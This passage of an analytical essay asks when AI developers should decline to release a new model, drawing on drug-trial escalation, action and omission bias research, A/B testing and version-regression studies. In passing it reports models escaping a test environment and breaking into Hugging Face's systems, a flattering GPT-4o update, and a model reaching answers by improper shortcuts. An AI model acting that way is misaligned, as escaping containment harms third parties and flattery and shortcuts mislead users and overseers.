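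Guedj and Scharfstein describe the difference with a formula. If a drug has probability p of passing Phase II, is worth X if it passes, and costs I to test, a firm should continue when pX − I is at least what it could get by stopping. A manager whose job depends on the drug adds a private benefit, b, to the value of continuing. Suppose the drug has a 10% chance of being worth $200 million, the trial costs $25 million, and stopping is worth nothing. Continuing loses $5 million on average, so the firm should stop. But if continuing is worth an extra $10 million to the manager, the manager will continue.

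The young firms behaved much as this predicts:

| | Young firms | Established firms |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | 6% | 12% |
| Drugs that moved from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 13.6% | 34.9% |

Young firms with plenty of cash were the most extreme. They took 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II, but only one of 31 went on to Phase III. Young firms with little cash were only slightly more likely than established firms to start a Phase II trial, perhaps because they first had to persuade outside investors to pay for it.

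Another possible explanation is that established firms had better drugs. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a study of more than 3,000 drug projects, found that established firms were more innovative than newer biotechnology companies, even after allowing for the size and range of their research. But better drugs alone would not explain why established firms were less likely to start Phase II trials, or why cash made so much difference among the young firms. Guedj and Scharfstein also acknowledge that b in the formula could represent the manager's excessive optimism rather than self-interest. An outsider could not tell from the decision which one drove it.

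Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, come closer to isolating a cause. They studied delays in one phase of a drug's trials that appeared unrelated to the drug's quality. Firms were much less likely to end a project after such a delay, although it gave them no reason to think the drug was more promising. The effect was stronger when the chief executive had personally started the project, and when their pay depended more on the share price. Reluctance to write off past spending may be part of the reason, but the effect of pay suggests that incentives mattered too.

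Established firms also hold on to weak drugs. A Novartis executive quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) said that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". At the magazine's figure of about $30,000 a day, that year would cost $11 million. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) asked in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* what prevents companies from adopting "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to stop a project earlier. People in the industry distinguish *progression-seeking*, looking for evidence that will carry a project to its next stage, from *truth-seeking*, running the test most likely to expose a fatal flaw.

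Some large drug companies hoped smaller firms would be better at dropping failing drugs. McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, argue that this was a mistake, because a start-up with one drug has even more reason to continue and often hopes to sell itself to a buyer who doesn't know the risks. They don't test this claim, but it agrees with Guedj and Scharfstein's figures. They also explain that stopping sooner can be more productive, because staff who keep working on a failing drug can't work on a better one. A firm that drops its failures quickly may therefore get its first success to market earlier. Likewise, an AI developer that spends weeks trying to rescue a weak candidate delays the next one.

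The drug company AstraZeneca has tried to improve its decisions by studying its own past projects. De Sousa, who worked in pharmaceutical development there, recommended this as a guide to managing later projects. But comparing a company's success rate before and after such a reform can be misleading. Suppose a company used to put 20 drugs into trials and win approval for two, and now puts in ten and still wins approval for two. Its success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. The company has saved money, but patients have no more new medicines than before. If it had put in only four drugs and won approval for one, the rate would have risen to 25% while the number of new medicines halved. The rate may also rise because the company moved to easier diseases or because the science improved in the same years. Companies also often reform after an unusually bad run, when results tend to improve anyway.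 Comparing the company with similar ones that did not reform would deal with some of these problems.

For AI developers, the most useful finding is probably the contrast between firms with one product and firms with many. A developer with several candidates in training resembles the established drug firms, since it can drop one and still have something to release. One that has put most of its computing power into a single model is more like the young firms. The comparison has an important limit. A drug firm that continues too long mostly wastes its investors' money, and a regulator must still approve the drug before it reaches the public, whereas an AI developer that ships a weak candidate exposes its users to it at once.

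### Commercial pressure on AI developers

AI developers have strong commercial reasons to keep releasing models. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), drawing on TIME's reporting, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. OpenAI reportedly planned to spend around $750 billion on computing through 2030. It was preparing for a possible stock-market listing by 2027, while Anthropic aimed to list as early as September 2026. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be.

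An upcoming stock market listing gives a company more reason to impress investors, and Guenzel and Liu's findings suggest that executives whose wealth depends on the share price may find it harder to drop a project. But investors also dislike public failures, so a listing could equally make a company more careful about a model with a known fault.

Releases now follow one another quickly. Between early July and mid-November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, along with smaller updates. This pace leaves less time to test each model, even if it also means a developer loses less by not shipping one.

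There is some evidence that competition has reduced testing. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for the company's work on severe risks, replied that automation had helped it find "a good balance". Automation can run a fixed set of tests faster, but it is less able to replace weeks of conversation with experienced testers, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed. A review's length is a weak measure of its quality, though, and these reports don't show that any particular model would have failed a longer review.

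A simple race explains the events of August 2026 less well. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue, yet it slowed its work on Astra and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Altman told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for caution, had said days earlier that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that these different positions could lead to different release timetables as both companies prepared to sell shares.

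Pressure from employees may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI had also just suffered a highly visible failure in July, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Repenning and Sterman's case studies suggest that a failure like that would draw a stronger response than a problem that careful work had prevented. OpenAI's response was also a delay, so it isn't evidence that a developer under pressure will readily choose a no-op.

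### The argument against pausing alone

Some developers defend shipping under competitive pressure as the responsible choice. Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026. In its revised policy, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

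The argument is coherent. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build a very powerful model first. If one would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the other 50%, the overall risk is 30%. If the careful developer withdraws, the risk rises to 50%. But the risk is also 50% if the careful developer stays in the race by becoming as careless as its rival. The argument therefore justifies continuing only for a developer that remains safer than its rivals while it competes.

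Every developer can also make this argument about the others. If they all accept it, none will pause, even if each would prefer that everyone did, which is the outcome Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. A company that benefits commercially from continuing may also overestimate how much safer it is than its competitors. The argument could still be right, but this risk is a good reason to ask for outside evidence.

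A pause might also influence other developers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the company's August pause could become a guide for handling safety concerns. Nobody can be sure in advance whether rivals will follow. If they do, the developer that pauses first won't be alone for long, but if they don't, the argument for continuing becomes stronger.

The case for continuing is much weaker for an ordinary update than for a whole generation of models. A developer that decides not to ship an update keeps its current model, its customers and its research programme. Someone who believes the world is safer with OpenAI among the leading developers could still have supported dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, since there is little sign that the company lost its place as a result.

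### The legal risk of slowing down together

If pausing alone is dangerous, developers could try to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

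The suit's claims are allegations, and public statements in favour of caution do not necessarily amount to an agreement. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from discussing release dates with competitors, even to allow more testing. The legal risk would be greater if two developers agreed to hold back their next models until both had finished certain tests. A developer does not need such an agreement to reject its own candidate because of its own test results.

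## Studies of judgement: when acting feels safer than waiting

Even a reviewer with no rival to beat and no career at stake might ship a candidate too readily, because acting feels better than doing nothing. Psychologists call this *action bias*, a tendency to act when doing nothing has the better expected result. The best-known evidence comes from football.

### Goalkeepers who jump

In a penalty kick, one player shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper in the way. The ball arrives in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to decide whether to jump left, jump right or stay in the centre at about the moment the kicker decides where to aim. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 kicks from top leagues and championships. All directions here are from the goalkeeper's side:

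| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicks that went there | 92 | 82 | 112 |
| Times the goalkeeper chose it | 141 | 18 | 127 |
| Saves after that choice | 20 (14.2%) | 6 (33.3%) | 16 (12.6%) |

Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 6.3% of penalty kicks, although 28.7% of kicks went there. Those who stayed saved a third of kicks, while those who jumped saved 13.4%. Bar-Eli and colleagues concluded that goalkeepers would do best to stay in the centre, given where kickers were aiming, and that they jump because standing still feels worse.

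The gap between a third and 13.4% is partly luck. Ten of the 18 kicks faced by goalkeepers who stayed went to the centre, about twice the usual share. The goalkeepers saved six of those ten and none of the other eight. A goalkeeper who stayed for every kick in the sample and saved six in ten of those to the centre would have saved about 17% overall, compared with 12% for always jumping left and 11% for always jumping right. Staying is still better, but by about five percentage points instead of twenty. That lead would have disappeared if the goalkeepers had saved four of the ten central kicks instead of six.

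If goalkeepers always stayed in the centre, kickers would adapt by aiming at the sides, and staying would become a bad choice. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that staying was best against the kicks players were taking at the time. Game theory gives a rough estimate of what would happen if both sides adapted fully. Using the paper's save rates, goalkeepers would stay about 11% of the time, jump left 41% and jump right 48%. Every kick would then have a 12% chance of being saved wherever the kicker aimed, so kickers couldn't gain by favouring one spot. By this estimate, goalkeepers do stay too rarely, but they should still jump for most kicks.

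*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) makes the objection more forcefully. It reanalyses Bar-Eli and colleagues' data together with other datasets, including 1,043 kicks from the German Bundesliga, and treats each penalty as a contest between two players who anticipate each other. It finds that goalkeepers were, on average, remarkably close to their best strategy, and concludes that jumping is a useful rule of thumb. Penalty kicks are therefore weaker evidence of a harmful bias than their fame suggests.

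The objection about adaptation matters less for model updates, because candidates don't get worse when the developer rejects more of them. If anything, engineers might respond by proposing better ones.

### Why standing still can feel worse

Bar-Eli and colleagues explain the jumping with *norm theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. People feel worse about a bad result when they can easily imagine how it might have gone differently, which is easier when the result followed an unusual choice. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) describes one of the original examples. Two people each have an accident while driving home from work, one on the usual route and the other on a new route taken for a change of scenery. Most people think the second driver will feel worse, although the accidents are equally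 bad.

Goalkeepers usually jump for a penalty kick, so one who jumps the wrong way seems unlucky, while one who stands still as the ball goes into the corner seems not to have tried. Such a norm can sustain itself, because people who fear they would regret breaking it will follow it.

To check this explanation, Bar-Eli and colleagues surveyed 32 of the 36 leading goalkeepers in Israel's top two divisions. Twenty-five considered jumping more normal than staying in the centre, which supports the first half of the explanation. The evidence on regret is much weaker. Asked how bad they would feel about conceding a goal after jumping left, jumping right or staying, 17 goalkeepers rated all three equally, 15 of them at the maximum. Of the other 15, 11 would feel worse after staying and four would feel worse after jumping. If goalkeepers were equally likely to regret either choice more, a split at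 least this strong in the predicted direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The survey also didn't test whether goalkeepers who expected to regret staying more actually jumped more often.

### Regret after an earlier loss

Larger experiments support the link between regret and what people consider normal. Researchers had usually found that people regret action more than inaction. In an example by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, one investor loses out by switching shares and another loses the same amount by not switching. Most people think the one who switched will feel more regret.

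Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, suspected that this depends on what happened beforehand. They told 165 Dutch students about two football coaches. One fields three new players, the other keeps the same team, and both lose 3–0. A third of the students learned that both teams had won their previous match 4–0, a third that both had lost it 4–0, and the rest heard nothing about it. The students then said which coach would feel more regret.

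| Previous match | Coach who changed the team | Coach who kept the team |
|---|---|---|
| Won 4–0 | 50 | 5 |
| No information | 41 | 14 |
| Lost 4–0 | 18 | 37 |

After a loss, most students thought the coach who did nothing would feel worse. A second experiment, with 75 students, suggested that this was because that coach seemed more responsible for the new defeat. After an earlier loss, students rated the responsibility of the coach who kept the same team at 5.2 out of 7, against 3.2 for the coach who changed it. These ratings accounted statistically for the effect of the earlier result on regret. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) reports that a later study replicated the reversal.

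An earlier loss makes inaction seem more regrettable only when it suggests that a change is needed. In a third experiment, 100 students considered two amateur teams that had both lost their previous game. When the loss was to another amateur team, 38 of 50 students expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret. When it was to one of the best professional teams in the country, only 27 of 50 did, because losing to professionals is little evidence that an amateur team needs new players.

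A developer whose users are complaining about the current model is like the losing coach. Keeping that model is like fielding the same team again, and if the complaints continue, people will ask why the developer did nothing. Releasing a new model that doesn't help at least shows that the developer tried. But if the last release caused the trouble, the natural change may be to hold the next one back. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 fits this pattern, because it followed a serious public failure in July, but OpenAI may simply have judged that the model was not good enough.

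These students were guessing how fictional coaches would feel rather than choosing a team themselves, and people don't always choose the option they expect to regret least.

### The appeal of doing something

Some people may prefer action even without an earlier failure. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) asked people about hypothetical choices, such as which of two natural sites to help. Respondents preferred improving one site to preventing the other from getting worse, even though the wording made it arbitrary which site was which. Some chose a gain even though they had to cause a loss to get it. A reviewer may have the same preference when a candidate model is better at coding but worse at something else, because the improvement is an achievement, while preserving the current model's strengths changes nothing.

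Patt and Zeckhauser stress that people often have good reasons for preferring to act. Someone who acts can learn from the result and show others what they can do. The preference becomes a bias when people carry it over to situations where those reasons don't apply. Patt and Zeckhauser found this bias even when people had no employer or public to impress, but an audience probably makes it stronger. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that action bias is especially likely when people can get credit for responding to a risk, which adds to the career incentives for shipping.

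*Are actions better than inactions?* (Sunderrajan and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments in which people rated actions more favourably than inactions, and chose them more often, when they had no other information. A release reviewer has test results and colleagues' opinions, so a mild general preference for action might make little difference when the tests show a clear regression.

People can also fail to think of an option at all. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams and colleagues (2021) asked participants to strengthen a Lego structure so that it could support a brick above a figurine's head. Each added brick reduced their payment, and the best solution was to remove one. Only 41% did so, compared with 61% of participants who were reminded that removing bricks was free. Many who didn't remove a brick would presumably have done so if they had thought of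 it.

This applies most directly to the contents of a candidate. Engineers who find a fault may add another reward signal or round of training before they consider removing the adjustment that caused it. The no-op differs slightly, because the developer keeps the current model instead of removing something. But people meeting to discuss how to fix a candidate may similarly never consider whether to release one at all.

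### Money already spent

The developer has already paid to train a candidate by the time it reaches review. That money is a *sunk cost*, which no decision can recover, so it shouldn't affect whether to ship. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. When the company had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 people would spend the last million to finish the plane. When it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would spend a million on it.

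Feldman and Wong thought that the lost money might not be the only reason people continue. In scenarios like this one, continuing usually means approving more money, which feels like taking action, and bad news makes people want to act. They ran four experiments with a similar radar project that had used half of its budget. Some participants read that the project would end unless they acted to fund it, while others read that it would continue unless they acted to stop it.

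The second group was less willing to continue, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply followed the default. In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, willingness to continue averaged 57 out of 100 when continuing was the action and 40 when stopping was. The effect was smaller in the later experiments, and in the second experiment it was too uncertain to rule out chance. Across all four, the average difference was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53), a fairly small to moderate effect.

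Every participant had the same sunk cost, so the experiments can't show how much of Arkes and Blumer's result came from the money already spent and how much from the wish to act. They suggest a simple change to release reviews, where usually only a launch needs approval. If reviewers also had to sign a decision to keep the current model, keeping it would feel like an action too, and they might choose it more readily after bad test results.

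Guenzel and Liu's findings on drug firms suggest that people are also reluctant to stop when real money is at stake, although managers may simply not want to admit that they backed a failure.

### When people prefer to do nothing

A large body of research has found the opposite tendency, called *omission bias*, in which people judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron demonstrated it in 1990 with a choice about vaccinating a child, who might die of flu without the vaccine or of side effects with it. Feldman and colleagues recount that parents often chose not to vaccinate, and that later studies found this preference even when the vaccine was slightly less dangerous than the disease.

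If reviewers think this way, we would expect them to be too slow to ship. Suppose the current model gives dangerous medical advice to 100 people a month, and a candidate update would fix all of those cases but give different dangerous advice to 60 other people. Shipping it would reduce the number of people who get dangerous advice by 40 a month, yet a reviewer may feel responsible for the 60 in a way that nobody does for the 100.

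Omission bias is at least as well supported as action bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a study that successfully repeated one of those experiments with 313 people and found an effect of at least 0.45 standard deviations on moral judgements. Feldman and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis that found strong effects overall, but they note that critics have disputed the vaccination results in particular.

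In Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias*, people always thought worse of an act than of an omission when both led to the worse of two outcomes. When both led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. A reviewer who expects a candidate model to succeed may therefore think about the credit for shipping it, while one who expects trouble may think about the blame.

*Status quo bias*, a preference for keeping things as they are, also seems to favour the current model. But at least part of what looks like status quo bias is omission bias, a reluctance to act. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron separated the two by inventing situations in which things would change unless somebody acted, and people still preferred to do nothing.

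A reluctance to act could protect the current model in the first week of a release review and help push the candidate out in the last. Before anyone has planned a launch, doing nothing keeps the current model in place. Once the launch has a date, an announcement and engineers ready to switch users over, the candidate will go out unless somebody steps in to stop it.

### Does it depend on what is normal?

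Feldman and colleagues think norm theory can reconcile the two sets of findings. On this theory, people avoid whichever choice would look unusual if it went wrong. A parent facing a choice that might kill a child would normally do nothing, so acting feels worse, whereas for a goalkeeper facing a penalty, standing still is the unusual choice.

Feldman's *What is normal?* divides normality into what a person has done before, what the situation leads others to expect, and what other people do. According to the later review, each affects regret separately, and the effects add up. All three make shipping normal at an AI developer that updates its models several times a year, has promised customers a new one, and has competitors releasing theirs. At a bank replacing the software that runs its accounts, waiting might be the norm, even with the same kind of people making the decision.

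The main evidence against this explanation comes from Baron and Ritov's own *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004). It found a bias towards what is normal, but this bias was small and couldn't account for omission bias. Whether a person caused the harm directly or indirectly mattered more. On that view, an executive who approves a harmful update would feel worse than one who leaves a harmful model in service, however routine updates had become. Norm theory is also too easy to apply afterwards, because one can say that shipping was normal if the developer shipped, or that something had changed the norm if it didn't. The theory explains a decision only if somebody established beforehand what was normal.

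These experiments tested goalkeepers, students and members of the public, so they can't settle how people who release AI models behave. A suitable experiment would give such people invented candidates for which shipping and keeping the current model have equal expected value. Half of the reviewers would have to approve each candidate before it could ship, and the other half would have to step in to stop it. The competing explanations predict different results:

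| If reviewers mainly... | Candidate ships only if they approve it | Candidate ships unless they stop it |
|---|---|---|
| prefer the existing model | No-op | No-op |
| avoid acting | No-op | Ship |
| like acting | Ship | No-op |
| follow a norm of shipping | Ship | Ship |

The experimenters could then vary the norm by telling some reviewers that their team had shipped its last ten candidates and others that it had declined four of the ten. Only norm theory predicts a difference between the two groups. But reviewers might also take ten releases as a sign that the team builds good models, so they would need to know that each candidate's prospects don't depend on the earlier ones.

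The experiment would need about 100 reviewers in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who ship, if each reviewer made one decision. Few people at any one company make such decisions, so finding enough reviewers would be difficult. Asking each one about a dozen candidate models would reduce the number needed. It would also show whether reviewers differ in their biases, as Baron and Ritov's subjects did, some of whom favoured action and others inaction. A panel could appear unbiased on average and still ship or decline a particular model because of which members were present.

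## What product experiments and version comparisons show

A reviewer's biases would matter less if engineers could usually predict which changes will help. Web companies have the best records on this, because the larger ones test thousands of changes a year on randomly chosen users. Most of those changes don't help.

### How often a change helps

Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates from several companies, but the companies don't all define success the same way. Microsoft counts a change as a success if it improves the key measure it was designed to improve, according to a passage quoted in *Real-world experiments*. The figure for Google, which Kohavi (2014) took from a book by Jim Manzi, is the share of experiments that led to a business change.

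| Company | Success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | Improving the measure the designers had in mind |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | The same, in a product that engineers have already improved many times |
| Google | 10% | Leading to a business change |
| Airbnb search | 8% | Raising the share of visitors who book |

Google's rate describes decisions about whether to ship, while the others describe test results, which may not match those decisions.

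A change that doesn't improve a product may still be harmless. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested made things significantly better, a third made no clear difference and a third made things significantly worse. Shipping all of them would therefore have done harm about as often as good. *The frequentist vs Bayesian split in online experimentation* (Georgiev, 2024) likewise puts the median true effect of online experiments at about zero. Among 318 older website tests in *Squoosh Bench* (2026), the new version won 137, the original won 113 and 68 had no clear winner. People may be more likely to keep records of tests with a clear result, so the share with a clear winner is probably too high.

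Even successful experiments usually bring small gains. In *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026), Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total, and that the average successful one added 0.3%. They also retested a published claim, based on an experiment with 919 visits, that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raised clicks by 55%. In three new experiments, each with about two million users or more, clicks rose by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

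### A few large gains

Averages hide the rare change that helps a lot. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied about 1,505 experiments at Bing and found that extreme true gains were far more common than a bell curve would predict. The best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains, according to a later version of the paper quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*.

If the distribution of gains has fat tails, a small test is enough to reveal the huge gains that matter most, so a company can test more ideas with fewer users each. If gains followed a bell curve, a small test would rarely change the company's decision, and it should put its users into a few large tests. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that Bing's tests, which averaged about 20 million users each, were larger than necessary, and that Bing should try more ideas in smaller tests.

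The same figures suggest that a company loses little by rejecting most changes. If the best two of 100 ideas would bring three-quarters of the total gain, a company can ship only those two, keep most of the benefit and spare its users the other 98 changes. But an AI developer can't safely copy the small tests, because a test just large enough to detect a huge benefit will miss a rare harm.

Some changes that appear to win a test have no effect. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte analysed 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects they examined were truly zero. Of the results significant at the 5% level, 18% to 25% were false positives. This roughly matches the earlier calculation of how far to trust a good test result.

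Experimenters also make false results more likely by stopping a test when the result looks good. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. In those tests, early stopping raised the share of false discoveries from 33% to 40%. An AI developer that extends a trial until users' ratings of the candidate look good enough would make the same mistake.

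### Why teams ship changes that show no gain

A *flat* result shows no clear difference between the versions. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) advises teams to discard unsuccessful versions as early as possible. It calls them "non-successful" rather than bad because the idea may be sound and the team may have built it poorly. Google's low rate suggests that large companies drop most changes that fail to help, although published figures rarely separate flat results from harmful ones.

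A company can have good reasons to ship a change that shows no clear gain in a test. The new version may cost less to run, simplify the code or prepare for a later feature. It may also bring a gain too small for the test to detect. In Azevedo and colleagues' model, a company ships every change whose expected effect is positive, so a slightly encouraging result is enough even if it isn't statistically significant. But their model doesn't include the burden of switching, which falls on users who must adapt to a new AI model.

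A flat result can also hide a small loss. Suppose a test can reliably detect only changes of 1% or more, and a team ships 20 changes that look flat in testing but each make the product 0.2% worse. Together they make it about 4% worse, which would cancel two-thirds of what Airbnb's search team gained in a year and a half.

Teams can more easily ship an update they already favour if they haven't agreed beforehand what result would justify it. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) argues that a company can't control the risk of a bad release without an explicit rule linking test results to the decision. Suppose an update has no real effect, and the team checks ten unrelated measures that each have a 5% chance of appearing to improve. If one improvement is enough to ship, the team has about a 40% chance of shipping the update.

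### What an A/B test misses

A/B tests are often short. Bing's typically lasted a week. If people gradually stop checking a chatbot's answers, or come to rely on it in place of friends, a week-long test will show very little of that change. According to *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), Netflix usually runs its tests for several months, but tests that long slow innovation. An AI developer could instead release the new model and leave a small random group on the old one for some months. This would eventually reveal slow harms but wouldn't prevent them.

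Rare harms are hard to detect because of the sample size problems already described, and averages make them even harder to notice. If 100,000 people find a new model slightly more pleasant and three have a medical emergency because they followed its advice, the average rating goes up.

Some harms fall on people who aren't in the test. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fake reviews may like a model that writes better ones, while shoppers who read them are worse off. Users of the two versions can also affect each other. If two programmers share a project and only one has the new model, its mistakes may slow them both down equally, so the comparison will show no difference.

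People can like an answer that doesn't help them, as they did in OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update. Measures of use can mislead in a similar way. Bing's executives tracked "query share", the proportion of all web searches that went to Bing. But people who get poor results often search again, so a search engine can gain query share by getting worse. A developer would learn more from later outcomes, such as whether the code a model wrote still works after a month.

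*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* notes that some companies test mostly on new users because experimenting on existing customers is risky. New users haven't used the current model, so these tests can't show what existing users lose when an update replaces it.

### When a better model gets old questions wrong

That loss can be substantial even when the new model is better on average, because of negative flips, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu give an example from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model. Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

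In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how common such changes are. He asked two pairs of small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each, and counted performance on a question as better or worse only if the change was larger than random variation in the answers would explain.

| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
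| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions that got better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Questions that got worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |

Llama's score rose by 1.6 points even though the newer model did worse on about 200 questions. The losses also varied by subject. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, so a law firm that chose Qwen 3 for its higher average might have ended up with a worse model for its work. The exact counts are uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Cacioli gives higher figures for Llama, with 321 questions better and 270 worse. For Qwen, a simulation that shuffled the two versions at random could produce as many losses as he observed.

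Comparing one answer from each model is a poor way to find these changes. For the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the questions with a reliable change, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable.

Negative flips affect established users more than newcomers, because established users have learned what the old model is good at and use it for that. Suppose the old model can do 40 of 100 kinds of task, and the new one can do 50 but has lost 8 of the original 40. A newcomer who tries all 100 sees success rise from 40% to 50%. A customer who used the old model only for the 40 it could do sees success fall from 100% to 80%, until they discover the 18 new ones.

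Published rates can be hard to compare because papers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on negative flips in image recognition, divides the number of flips by all the items tested, which gives 8% in this example. Sheng and Lu divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 20%.

### Measured regressions between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is the best-known early study of changes between versions. Cacioli recounts that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Critics objected that the study partly measured changes in format rather than lost ability. In the coding test, for example, the June version added formatting marks around its code, so the code failed to run as delivered even when it was correct. Someone reading the answer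 would hardly have noticed the marks, but they would have caused real problems for a company whose software ran the code automatically.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, but newer work raises the same question. Yu and colleagues tested models as graders of search results and found a large regression between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. With one set of instructions, 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong with the newer model. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but that would lower overall accuracy by at most about 16 percentage points, and it fell by about 21, from 58% to 37%. The figure only makes sense as a share of all judgements, which means GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

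With a second, more structured set of instructions, however, GPT-5 Mini was a more accurate grader than GPT-4o Mini. The update had made the first set unsuitable, so customers using it would have had to rewrite it.

Format explains only a few of the regressions that Yu and colleagues examined in Google's Gemini Flash models. With the first set of instructions, format accounted for 4.6% of regressions, while in 31.3% the newer model gave too much weight to a single detail. In 18.3% of regressions with the second set, the newer model reasoned correctly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified the regressions, so it was partly judging its own mistakes, though people checked a sample of 50.

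Small updates can introduce far fewer new errors. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of judgements went from right to wrong under the first set of instructions. Going back to an older model also introduces errors. When moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 6.7% of judgements went from right to wrong, but when moving back, 21.8% did, because the newer model got many more right.

Other studies from 2026 found newer versions that were worse overall at particular kinds of work:

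- In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 25.3% of the levels in a set of long tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 21.2%. The newer model was still behind after both had feedback and a second attempt.
- In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), each new GPT and Gemini version did better than the last on science problems, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.7 and more often reached its answers by improper shortcuts.
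- In *AutoLab* (2026), three of four newer Chinese models improved at research and engineering tasks, while Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus.
- In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tested models at checking software requirements, Claude's accuracy rose from 65% with Opus 4.1 to 74% with Opus 4.7, but newer GPT versions became less predictable in how often they raised false alarms.

These results show that a higher version number is weak evidence of improvement at any particular task. They don't show that the developer should have kept the older model, because each study covers one kind of task and the update may have been well worth having for others.

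The evidence for improvement may be weakest for small updates. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) scored models on undesirable traits, such as flattering people in authority. Scores improved in 26 of 30 comparisons after a major new version, but in 12 of 22 after smaller updates, which is about what chance would produce. Some of the comparisons are between models of different sizes, and developers often make small updates for other reasons, such as speed. Still, a reviewer has less reason to expect improvement from a small update than from a major new version.

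### Reducing negative flips

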